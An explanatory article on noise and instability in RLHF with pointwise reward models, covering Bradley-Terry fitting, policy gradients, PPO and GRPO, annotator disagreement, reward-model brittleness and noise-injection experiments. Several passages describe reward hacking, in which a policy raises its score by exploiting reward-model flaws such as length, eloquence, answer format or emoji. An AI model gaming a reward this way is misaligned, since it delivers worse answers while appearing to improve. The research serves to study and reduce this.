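# Noise and instability when language models are trained on a fixed, absolute reward

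## What is an absolute reward, and how is it made from human comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. After its first training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in ordinary text, which is a different task from helping the person who typed a question. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this an objective mismatch. They add that for many things users want, such as a funny answer, nobody can write down a formula to train on. RLHF instead uses human judgements to train a separate model, the reward model, to give each answer a number. It then trains the language model to produce answers with high numbers.

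An absolute reward is a numerical score for one response on its own, without reference to other responses to the same prompt. Some authors call it a pointwise reward. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that the method assumes that a numerical score for each answer can express what the user wants, and that a neural network can approximate the function that gives the score. Noise and instability come from how comparisons determine the score and how training uses it to change the language model.

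### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the recipe that Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book (2026) treats as canonical. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned its GPT-3 language model on those answers. The contractors also ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on the rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and reinforcement learning trained it to produce answers that the reward model scored higher.

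The aim is a score, but people score inconsistently, and the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes comparisons as a way to handle this. Two labellers may give the same answer 7 and 5 out of 10, yet agree about which of two answers is better. Comparisons are also noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When OpenAI trained reward models on comparisons from four-fifths of the labellers, the models predicted those labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6%.

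Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The score gap is thus the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first response. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 0.2 gives about 0.55, a gap of 1 about 0.73 and a gap of 2 about 0.88. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the negative log-probability of the choices people made. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ the loss is

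$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is small when the model already puts the preferred response well ahead and grows when it has the order wrong.

Both formulas depend only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes neither the probability nor the loss. OpenAI therefore shifted all the InstructGPT scores before reinforcement learning so that the contractors' own answers had an average score of zero. This shift fixes one constant for the whole reward model, but comparisons within a prompt don't determine the separate constant for each prompt, called the prompt offset. This offset can add noise once training uses the scores one at a time.

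### Absolute, scalar and static

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number at the end of a response. It is trained on pairs of responses, but in use it scores one response to one prompt. It therefore works as an absolute scorer despite having learned only from comparisons, and the training loss does not ensure that its scores are comparable across prompts.

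Discussions of this reward often conflate three properties that can vary separately: it is absolute, fixed and scalar. It is absolute because the model scores each response alone, whereas a relative reward depends on the other responses to the prompt. It is fixed because the model is not updated. A language model that picks the better of two answers gives a relative reward even if it is never updated. The reward is scalar because it is a single number. Process reward models, which score every step of a chain of reasoning, return several numbers for one response but are just as absolute.

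The reward is static if developers freeze the reward model while the language model trains against it, but they can also retrain the reward model as the language model changes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a loop in which people compare answers from the current best model, a new reward model learns from those comparisons, and the language model is trained again. Most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT, however, came from the supervised models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tested a variant that keeps training the reward model on fresh outputs mixed with 10% of older data, because the old reward model may no longer be good enough for the current language model. After every such update, the reward is still one number for one answer, so retraining makes the reward less stale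 but does not change the other two properties.

### From a score to an update

The language model in training is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: the probability, given parameters $\theta$, of producing response $y$ to prompt $x$. In the simplest version of the algorithm the policy samples a response, the reward model scores it, and the parameters move by

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

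The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled response more likely. The score scales the step in that direction, and a negative score reverses it. Following this policy gradient, averaged over many samples, raises the expected score.

With raw scores the average takes a long time to emerge. If all the scores are positive, every sampled response becomes more likely, good or bad, and the better ones win only because they get a slightly larger push. The standard cure is to subtract a baseline $b(x)$, for example the average score of the policy's responses to that prompt. The remainder, $A = r(x,y) - b(x)$, is the advantage. It is positive for responses that beat the baseline and negative for the others. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses sum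 to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B to one prompt, and 55 prefer A. During reward model training, when A's score is 0.2 above B's, each vote for A pushes the gap up with a force of 0.45 and each vote for B pushes it down with a force of 0.55. The 55 votes for A then balance the 45 for B, so the gap settles at about 0.2. The model might score A at 1.3 and B at 1.1.

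Suppose the policy can produce only these two answers and has a single parameter $z$, with $\pi(A) = \sigma(z)$. It starts at $z = 0$, where each answer has probability one half. The gradient of $\log \pi(A)$ is then $+0.5$, and the gradient of $\log \pi(B)$ is $-0.5$. With raw scores and a step size of 1, sampling A moves $z$ by $1.3 \times 0.5 = +0.65$, and sampling B moves it by $1.1 \times (-0.5) = -0.55$. The average update is $+0.05$, which favours A, but the update from any single sample is more than ten times as large and has an even chance of going in the wrong direction. Subtracting the average score of 1.2 gives advantages of $+0.1$ for A and $-0.1$ for B. Either sample now moves $z$ by $+0.05$, which raises the probability of A from 0.50 to about 0.51.

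The baseline removes all the noise here only because there are two equally likely answers; with a real vocabulary, it would reduce the noise but not eliminate it. A baseline also can't correct a wrong score. If the reward model had mistakenly given B a score of 1.5, every sample would have pushed the policy towards B just as steadily.

### PPO, GRPO and the KL penalty

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples and limits how far they can go. It tracks the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$ between the current probability of an action (for a language model, usually a token) and its probability when the batch was sampled, and maximises

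$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

with $\varepsilon$ commonly around 0.2. Once the probability has moved beyond that range in the direction the advantage favours, the gradient for that action is zero. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clipping as a cheap approximation to a trust region, a hard limit on how much the policy may change in one update. PPO's baseline is a learned value function, which predicts the reward still to come at each token. As *DeepSeekMath* notes, it is typically another model about as large as the policy. The reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes accurate predictions at the earlier ones harder to learn.

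Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the same paper introduced, does away with the value function. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ responses (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments), the reward model scores each one alone, and response $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

which applies to all of its tokens. The rewards going in are absolute; the comparison happens afterwards, in the arithmetic. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to a policy gradient with access to an oracle value function, so the missing value function costs little in the limit. Their result concerns how well the algorithm uses the scores, and does not vouch for the scores themselves. In finite groups the details matter.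 *OR Else* (2026) points to group size, the diversity of the rewards and the convention for the standard deviation, and adds a small constant to the denominator in case all scores are nearly equal. In the two-answer example the formula gives advantages of $+1$ and $-1$ under one convention and about $\pm 0.71$ under the other, where the plain baseline gave $\pm 0.1$, and a gap of 2 would have produced the same values as the gap of 0.2.

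The KL penalty is a charge for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. It takes its name from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In the InstructGPT recipe the quantity to maximise is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its starting point. The reason for the charge lies in the reward model, which learned from limited feedback and, as Chaudhari and colleagues argue, assigns inaccurate values to inputs unlike its training data. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss and leaves the reward as it is. Some recent training runs drop it altogether: *AgentMath* (2025), a system for mathematical problems, omits it to encourage exploration, and the RLHF Book reports a general decline in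 its use as developers moved to rewards that a program can verify. Dropping it seems easier to justify there than where a learned model estimates what people prefer.

### Four troubles that go by the name of instability

The problem in the first half of the worked example is high gradient variance. Updates computed from a few samples vary widely around their average, and they vary more when rewards are sparse. If the scores are sound, the average update is still in the right direction, so progress is usually just slow and erratic. Baselines and larger batches reduce the variance.

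Sudden large updates have a different cause. Taking many steps on the same batch without limiting how much the policy changes often leads to what Schulman and colleagues call "destructively large policy updates". Clipping and smaller steps address this problem directly. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Clipping with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, while the same objective with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged $-0.39$. That average was negative because of one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, and the policies were tiny networks, so the results are weak evidence about the size of the effect in language models.

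Updates can also vanish. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy is small, whether the average reward is high or low, and shows that the same holds for PPO. The two-answer policy shows why, since its average update equals $\pi(A)\,\pi(B)$ times the score gap. If the gap is 2, a clear preference, and the policy produces the better answer 1% of the time, the average update is about 0.02, compared with 0.5 when both answers are equally likely. The policy therefore changes very little, even though it still gives the worse answer almost every time. Neither clipping nor a baseline increases this average update. It grows if the policy samples good answers more often or if the reward separates the answers more widely.

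The remaining problem is that the reward model's score can rise while the quality of answers falls. Raising the score without improving what it is meant to measure is called reward hacking, and it can happen even when updates are moderate in size and consistent in direction. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move towards answers the reward model overrates, and a retrained reward model may stop overrating them. Larger batches don't help, because averaging removes random error but not errors the reward model repeats whenever it scores the same kind of answer.

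## What is lost when preferences become one number?

Some of the errors a reward model repeats arise before reinforcement learning begins, when developers fit one score per response to many people's choices. These errors would occur even if every labeller were perfectly careful, as two small examples show.

### A score gap records the vote, not the voters

Suppose 60% of people firmly prefer answer A to answer B and would always choose it, while the other 40% would always choose B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting score gap between the answers is the logarithm of the odds, $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If everyone were instead ambivalent and chose A 60% of the time, the labels would contain the same mix of votes and the fitted gap would again be 0.41. A model that always answers A would give 40% of the first population the answer they like less, but nobody in the second population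 would lose much.

More labels make the estimate of 0.41 more precise but do not distinguish the two populations. Asking each person twice would, because the two choices would always match in the first population but only 52% of the time in the second. But a reward model with one score per answer cannot represent this difference.

The reward gap also does not measure how strongly people feel. If 99 people in 100 think A is very slightly better, the gap is $\log 99 \approx 4.6$, about eleven times the gap of 0.41 for a 60–40 split in which everyone cares a lot. But training treats the gap as the amount by which A is better. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy for the 60–40 split multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. If the reference model produces each answer half the time and $\beta = 1$, the policy gives A 60% of the time, which matches the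 vote. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gives A 98% of the time, so the answer that 40% of people prefer appears only 2% of the time.

### A cycle leaves no gap at all

In the second example, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by two votes to one. This can happen even when each person's preferences are consistent. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, the majority preferences form this cycle.

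The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the model predicts a probability of one half for every pair. A wins two-thirds of its comparisons with B, which adds $2/3 - 1/2 = 1/6$ to the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to A's score. A wins a third of its comparisons with C, which subtracts the same amount. The terms for B and C cancel in the same way, so the gradient is zero. Because the log-likelihood is concave in the scores, equal scores maximize it.

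The reward model therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although people prefer one answer to the other by two to one. Its average loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, whereas predicting a probability of two-thirds for the preferred answer in each of the three pairs would lower the loss to 0.637. Neither more data nor a larger network removes this gap. Some preference models can represent cycles, but they don't give each answer a single score.

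### Four sources of scoring error

Careless or inconsistent labels are the most familiar source of scoring error. A labeller may misread an answer, get tired, or choose differently on a second look. If these errors are random, collecting more labels averages out their effect on which answer ranks first, but the errors still shrink the gap between the scores. For example, if answers A and B have a true gap of 2, 88% of careful labels favour A. Flipping one label in ten at random lowers that share to about 80% and the fitted gap to about 1.4, however many labels developers collect. A labeller who habitually picks the longer answer when tired causes a worse problem, because those errors consistently favour longer answers.

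Real disagreement between people also causes error that is partly random. When only one or two people judge each pair, the label depends on who judged it. Using more labellers removes this randomness, but the score then reflects the average of that pool, and a different pool would have a different average. Preferences that fit no single ordering, such as the cycle above, cause purely systematic error.

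The reward model can also rely on the wrong features. If preferred answers in the training data tend to be longer or more confident, it may learn to reward length or confidence. This systematic error is the easiest for a policy to exploit, because lengthening an answer is easier than making it correct.

The label errors are random in the sense that they would differ if developers collected the labels again. Once developers train the reward model on those labels and freeze it, the errors are fixed, and sampling more responses from the policy does not average them out.

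### How often do annotators agree?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compare 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Four people judged each pair and could call the answers equal. The fourth person agreed with the majority of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting cases where only one side said "equal" as half an agreement. This half credit makes agreement look higher than it was. A fourth person who answered at random, in the same proportions as the majority labels, would have scored about 55%.

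The InstructGPT labellers agreed more often, 72.6% of the time, but on different prompts and answers. An agreement rate doesn't distinguish carelessness from real disagreement. When people choose between two answers, agreement of about 73% could mean that every pair splits them 84 to 16, or that they are unanimous on 45% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. A reward model that always matched the majority would contradict a single person's label 16% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. Developers who know only the agreement rate can't tell how much of a reward model's apparent error they could remove.

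Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, argue that a preference label hides too much of the reasoning behind it. Annotators weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity differently, but the reward model is trained only on which answer they preferred. They trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic that covers helpfulness and harmlessness. None reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74. ROC-AUC measures how well scores separate preferred from rejected answers, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect.

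Noisy labels alone can't explain that result. When Oprea and Bâra added four measurements of each answer (its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt), the best model reached 0.84. All four come from text the models already had, so some of the shortfall was due to what the models had failed to learn from that text. The added measurements improved the prediction of labels, though, and if annotators favour long answers out of habit, measuring length will help predict that habit too.

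### A reward model checked against its own training data

A reward model can disagree with people even on the comparisons it learned from. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) tested a 435-million-parameter reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant on the 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs in its training data. In 26% of them, the model gave the higher score to the answer that the human had rejected. An earlier version that had not trained on those pairs did so in 43%. Training on the human choices corrected 26% of all pairs but reversed 8% that the earlier version had ordered correctly.

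That 26% is a rate of disagreement with the human labels, not necessarily a rate of mistakes, because many of the human labels may be wrong. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, label the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and it found no difference on either in 73% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, it agreed with the human choice 86% of the time when both versions of the reward model had also agreed with the human, but only 34% of the time when both had disagreed. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model share a bias from similar training text. The study could not rule this out because the original training data are not public.

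The evidence that the scores depend on the wrong features is clearer. Revel and colleagues regressed the scores, which ran from about −8.5 to 6.2, on 19 properties of the answers. Other things equal, a harmless answer scored 2.09 points higher than a harmful one, as the developers intended. Eloquence added 0.81 points, although nobody had asked for it to be rewarded. In the earlier version, eloquence had added 1.40 points, so training on human comparisons reduced this bias but did not remove it.

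In a further test, another language model changed the tone of a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. If a preferred answer became less positive in tone, the odds that the reward model would switch to favoring the other answer rose by 13%. These effects are modest, but a policy can exploit the same feature thousands of times during training.

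### Small rewordings, large changes

Reward models with excellent test results are brittle too. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) takes RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model must score the better of two answers higher, and alters its questions and answers in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. It tests ten leading reward models, seven that give each answer a score and three language models that choose between two answers.

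One of the scorers, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, reversed its preference on one pair after only a few words were changed. Paraphrasing lowered its accuracy from 83% to 68%, on a test where guessing gives 50%. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box and the incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a smaller Skywork model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%, evidently because it had learned to reward the box. InternLM2, a 20-billion-parameter model, stayed at about 95%, so scorers don't have to rely on the format.

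Programming problems gave the most extreme result. Wu and colleagues added the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the incorrect one. These comments don't change how either program runs, but the smallest model's accuracy fell from 96% to 10%. When both programs had the comment "bad", its accuracy fell only to 90%.

These accuracy figures understate the problem for an absolute reward. Some changes kept two answers in the same order but shifted their scores substantially. Wu and colleagues warn that such shifts may destabilise reinforcement learning, which uses the scores themselves. Subtracting the average score for a prompt does not remove differences caused by wording, because the policy samples differently worded answers to the same prompt.

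Part of the measured drop may be legitimate. A language model wrote the paraphrases, with only small manual checks that they kept the meaning, and an answer full of typing errors arguably deserves a lower score. Wu and colleagues therefore mainly measured whether the two answers stayed in the same order after both had been altered in the same way. A given wording gets the same score every time, so the paraphrasing errors are repeatable, though they may look random because they can go in either direction. The preference for boxed answers always favours the same format.

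Wu and colleagues then trained their own reward model with an added penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, the average loss of accuracy under all the alterations fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but accuracy on the unaltered questions also fell, from 70.6% to 66.4%. Both this model and the unpenalised version learned from numerical ratings rather than comparisons, and the unpenalised version was still brittle, so switching from the Bradley-Terry loss to direct ratings does not cure the problem.

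### Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

Many researchers hold that people compare items more reliably than they rate them. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), on evaluating search results, states that comparisons ensure better agreement between assessors. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), on evaluating chatbots, gives the usual reason, which is that a rater has to keep to one standard across all items, while someone comparing two items has to consider only those two.

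In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) found that single comparisons were less noisy than single ratings, and typically faster to collect, in a variety of simple tasks on Mechanical Turk. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) describes seven such experiments, in each of which the researchers randomly assigned 100 workers to either compare or rate. When the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons, these very often contained more errors than the direct comparisons did.

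Even when a comparison is less noisy than a rating, it carries less information. Choosing one of two answers conveys at most one bit, while a seven-point rating can convey up to 2.8 bits. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparisons give the better estimate only when their noise is low enough to make up for this. The task may matter too. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalysed Mechanical Turk data of this kind and found the strongest statistical evidence of a difference between rating and comparing on the more subjective tasks, such as judging taglines. This is weak evidence about the size of the difference, because the datasets ranged from 388 to 1,000 responses and larger datasets produce stronger statistical evidence for the same effect.

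Judging a language model's answers is more subjective than most of these tasks, and the case for comparisons is less clear there. Bansal and colleagues collected both comparisons and ratings from 1 to 7 for the same 500 pairs of answers. The two methods disagreed on 59.4% of pairs. Most of these disagreements involved a tie under one method but not the other, and the methods preferred opposite answers on only 14.2% of all pairs. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same proportions of each verdict would have disagreed on about 67% of pairs, so the methods agreed only a little more often than chance. Different people did the rating and the comparing, so some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people.

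The study does not show whether ratings or comparisons were closer to the truth. That is hard to establish because each method did better in the training experiment when people used the same method to judge the results. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, and another on its comparisons. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, and measured how often people preferred the chosen answers to those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers, the reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated answers, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.

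AI judges can be less reliable when they compare answers than when they score each one alone. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers and had another model rewrite the one a judge ranked lower to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering. Across four open language models used as judges, the rewrite reversed the verdict in about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of cases in which the judge scored each answer alone. On a separate set of answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well, the judges gave identical scores to 85–93% of pairs but called a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons. Style seems to determine which answer an AI judge picks when it has to choose between two equally good ones.

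A judge that gave every answer a 6 would never change its verdict, so a low reversal rate does not prove good judgement. The result also concerns AI judges rather than people. But developers now often use language models to label preference data, and a reward model trained on those comparisons can learn their bias toward assertive wording and apply it to every score.

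## How does a scoring error make training unstable?

A policy-gradient step multiplies a direction by the score, so whatever is wrong with the score goes into the step. Suppose the reward model's score is $r^*(x,y) + c(x) + e(x,y)$. Here $r^*$ is the score that would represent the intended preference, $c$ is the prompt offset and $e$ is the remaining scoring error. One sampled response then contributes

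$$\hat g = \big(r^*(x,y) + c(x) + e(x,y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The effect of $e$ depends on whether it changes each time the model scores a response or stays the same.

### Fresh error and fixed error

Suppose $e$ is fresh: each scoring draws a new value with mean zero, as can happen when an AI judge samples its verdict. Averaging over those draws gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathbb{E}[e \mid x,y]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0,$$

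so the expected gradient stays the same. The variance of a one-sample estimate rises by $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error, and averaging over $N$ samples divides this extra variance by $N$.

In the two-answer example, where a baseline left advantages of $\pm 0.1$, every sample moved the parameter $z$ by $+0.05$. If each score also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, each update has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single sample then moves the policy the wrong way about 46% of the time. An average of 100 samples does so 16% of the time, and an average of 400 does so about 2% of the time.

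If $e$ is instead a fixed function of the prompt and response, it doesn't average out:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[e(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[e(x,y)\big].$$

Training pushes the policy to increase the sum of the intended reward and the average error. In the two-answer example, the reward model mistakenly scored B at 1.5, so every sample favoured B, and 400 samples would give the same wrong answer as one.

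A frozen reward model makes mostly fixed errors, but some of them still behave much like fresh noise. If the model overrates some wordings and underrates others with no pattern, a policy that rarely writes the same long answer twice meets a new error in almost every sample, and the effects of these errors on the policy mostly cancel out. Errors tied to a feature the policy can control do not cancel out. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes an early run in which the reward model mistakenly favoured emoji and the # sign, and the policy soon began to put them at random places in its answers.

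### Prompt offsets

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to one prompt 5.1 and 4.9, and two answers to another prompt $-2.9$ and $-3.1$. Both gaps are 0.2, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the same preference for each pair, about 55 to 45. But without a baseline, training makes either answer to the first prompt more likely whenever the policy samples it, and either answer to the second less likely. Subtracting each prompt's mean score gives $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ for both prompts.

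A single baseline for the whole reward model doesn't do this. The mean of the four scores is 1, and subtracting it leaves 4.1 and 3.9 for the first prompt and $-3.9$ and $-4.1$ for the second. Dong and colleagues used this kind of shift to make PPO more stable, subtracting 4.82 from the scores of one reward model and 14.4 from those of a larger one. They had trained both models on the same comparisons, so the difference of almost 10 points doesn't reflect a difference in what people preferred.

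The offset cancels in the exact gradient, just as a baseline does, but training estimates that gradient from samples. If the policy gives each answer to the first prompt half the time, a sample of the better answer moves $z$ by $+2.55$ and a sample of the worse answer moves it by $-2.45$. The average is $+0.05$, but it takes 2,500 samples to reduce the standard error to $0.05$. For the second prompt, whose scores are closer to zero, it takes 900.

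PPO's learned value function should remove the offset, but it has to learn the offset first. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. Equivalent rewards have the same Bradley-Terry loss, but the paper proves that PPO may make different updates for them, even when it starts from the same value function. If the value function predicts 4 for the first prompt, for example, the advantages are $+1.1$ and $+0.9$, and training still pushes up the probability of both answers.

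A wrong prediction that depends only on the prompt adds variance but doesn't change the expected gradient. PPO usually also uses the predicted values at later tokens to judge earlier ones, and errors there can bias the gradient. The proof shows that the updates differ but not that they destabilise training, and the paper's experiments compare whole algorithms without isolating the offset. GRPO removes the offset exactly by subtracting the group mean, and the pairwise algorithm that Wu, Zhu and colleagues propose removes it by using only score differences.

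Clipping can also stop the offset's pushes on different answers from cancelling as they do in the exact gradient, because it removes some pushes and leaves others. Suppose a batch contains one sample of each answer to the first prompt, and PPO takes several steps on it with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and no baseline. The two large pushes nearly cancel, so the better answer gains slowly until its probability passes 0.6, which is 1.2 times its starting value. Clipping then sets its gradient to zero. The worse answer has become less likely but still has a positive reward, so it keeps its full push of 4.9, and nothing opposes it. If the scores had been centred at $\pm 0.1$, clipping would have removed both pushes.

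### Do the score gaps grow without limit?

The size of the gaps between scores also matters. Multiplying every score by ten makes a plain policy-gradient step ten times as large. With a KL penalty, it has the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\beta$ by ten. Adam, the optimiser commonly used for neural networks, rescales its steps, which cancels much of any uniform change in the gradient. It does not correct gaps that are too wide on only some prompts, or a reward that has grown relative to the KL penalty.

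Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, argue that reward model training itself makes the scores run away. For one comparison with score gap $\delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$, the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \delta} = \sigma(\delta) - 1,$$

which is negative for every finite gap. Gradient descent therefore always widens the gap, and the loss reaches its lower limit only as the gap goes to infinity. Niu and colleagues conclude that, without explicit regularisation, the scores must grow indefinitely.

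The derivative is correct for a pair on which all the labels agree. If a share $p$ of the labels favours answer A and the rest favour B, the derivative of the average loss becomes $\sigma(\delta) - p$, where $\delta$ is now A's score minus B's. It reaches zero when $\delta$ equals the log-odds of $p$, which is why the gap settled at 0.2 in the 55–45 example. If the gap grows past that point, training narrows it. A finite optimum exists unless $p$ is 0 or 1, as it is for every pair with a single label.

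Real data often look like the case Niu and colleagues describe when each pair is considered alone. HH-RLHF, for example, marks one answer in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected, and a single labeller's ranking of several answers never contradicts itself. But a reward model uses the same parameters for every pair, so it cannot set each gap separately. If some labellers prefer the longer answer and others prefer the shorter one on similar prompts, their labels push the parameters in opposite directions, much as contradictory labels on one pair would. The OpenAssistant reward model that Revel and colleagues tested still disagreed with 26% of its training labels, so it was far from the perfect separation that endless growth requires. A large network trained for long enough might reach that separation by memorising its labels.

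Even then the gap would grow slowly, because the pull on it weakens as it widens, from 0.12 at a gap of 2 to 0.01 at a gap of 4.6. A gap that could move freely would grow with the logarithm of training time, so ten times as many steps would add about 2.3. Developers may also stop early. Dong and colleagues, for example, trained their reward models for a single pass through the data.

There is evidence for a weaker claim, that score gaps are too large. Dong and colleagues compared the probabilities implied by their smaller reward model's scores with the human labels. People preferred an answer less often than predicted when the predicted probability was high, and more often when it was low. Score gaps that are too large would produce both errors, and would make PPO take larger steps than the human preferences justify. Niu and colleagues also worry about single extreme scores, which distort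 a group's statistics in GRPO.

### Adding noise to a reward model's scores

Dong and colleagues tested how much noise in the scores matters by adding noise to them. They compared PPO with their own method, RAFT, which samples 32 responses to each prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one, fine-tunes the policy on those responses, and repeats. The policy was LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, and a 3-billion-parameter reward model supplied the scores.

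Dong and colleagues added noise to the scores in three ways. The first added random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to every score. The second gave each prompt a 20% chance of being affected, and all responses to an affected prompt received noise with a mean of $-0.75$, $-0.25$, 0.5 or 1, chosen at random. The third made the same random choice separately for each response. The researchers then measured the reward without the noise.

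With noise, PPO learned much more slowly and ended with a lower reward. Dong and colleagues also report that biased noise made PPO converge to a different model. RAFT's learning curve with noise stayed close to its curve without noise.

RAFT tolerates scoring errors partly because it selects responses by rank. If the true scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 32 responses scores 2.07 above the mean on average. If the scores also contain independent noise with the same standard deviation, the response that looks best still has a true score 1.46 above the mean on average. A bias shared by all responses to a prompt doesn't change their order, so it doesn't affect which one is selected.

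The comparison does not isolate the effect of ranking, because RAFT chose among 32 responses to each prompt while PPO sampled only one. Dong and colleagues also left out the usual shift of the scores in this test, so PPO's value function had to learn a large offset as well as handle the noise. They report the results as curves without error margins, and they do not say whether a prompt or response kept its bias for the whole run. If it did, part of the added error was fixed, which could explain why PPO reached a different model. If they redrew the bias each time, the noise had the same mean everywhere and left the exact gradient unchanged, so the damage must have come from finite samples, the value function or clipping.

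Ranking did not protect against the reward model's fixed errors. In a separate test, Dong and colleagues trained against two weaker reward models and used the 3-billion-parameter model as a stand-in for the true reward. Under both RAFT and PPO, the stand-in's score rose and then fell, while the weaker model's score kept rising or levelled off. With the weakest reward model, RAFT reached a higher peak than PPO but then lost much of its gain.

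### Flipping the verdicts of a checker

Most later noise tests use tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The program scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0, and researchers flip some of these scores. They can then compare the result with training on the correct scores, a comparison that is impossible when nobody knows the true score. But rewards between 0 and 1 cannot have large offsets or growing gaps, so these tests cover only the error term.

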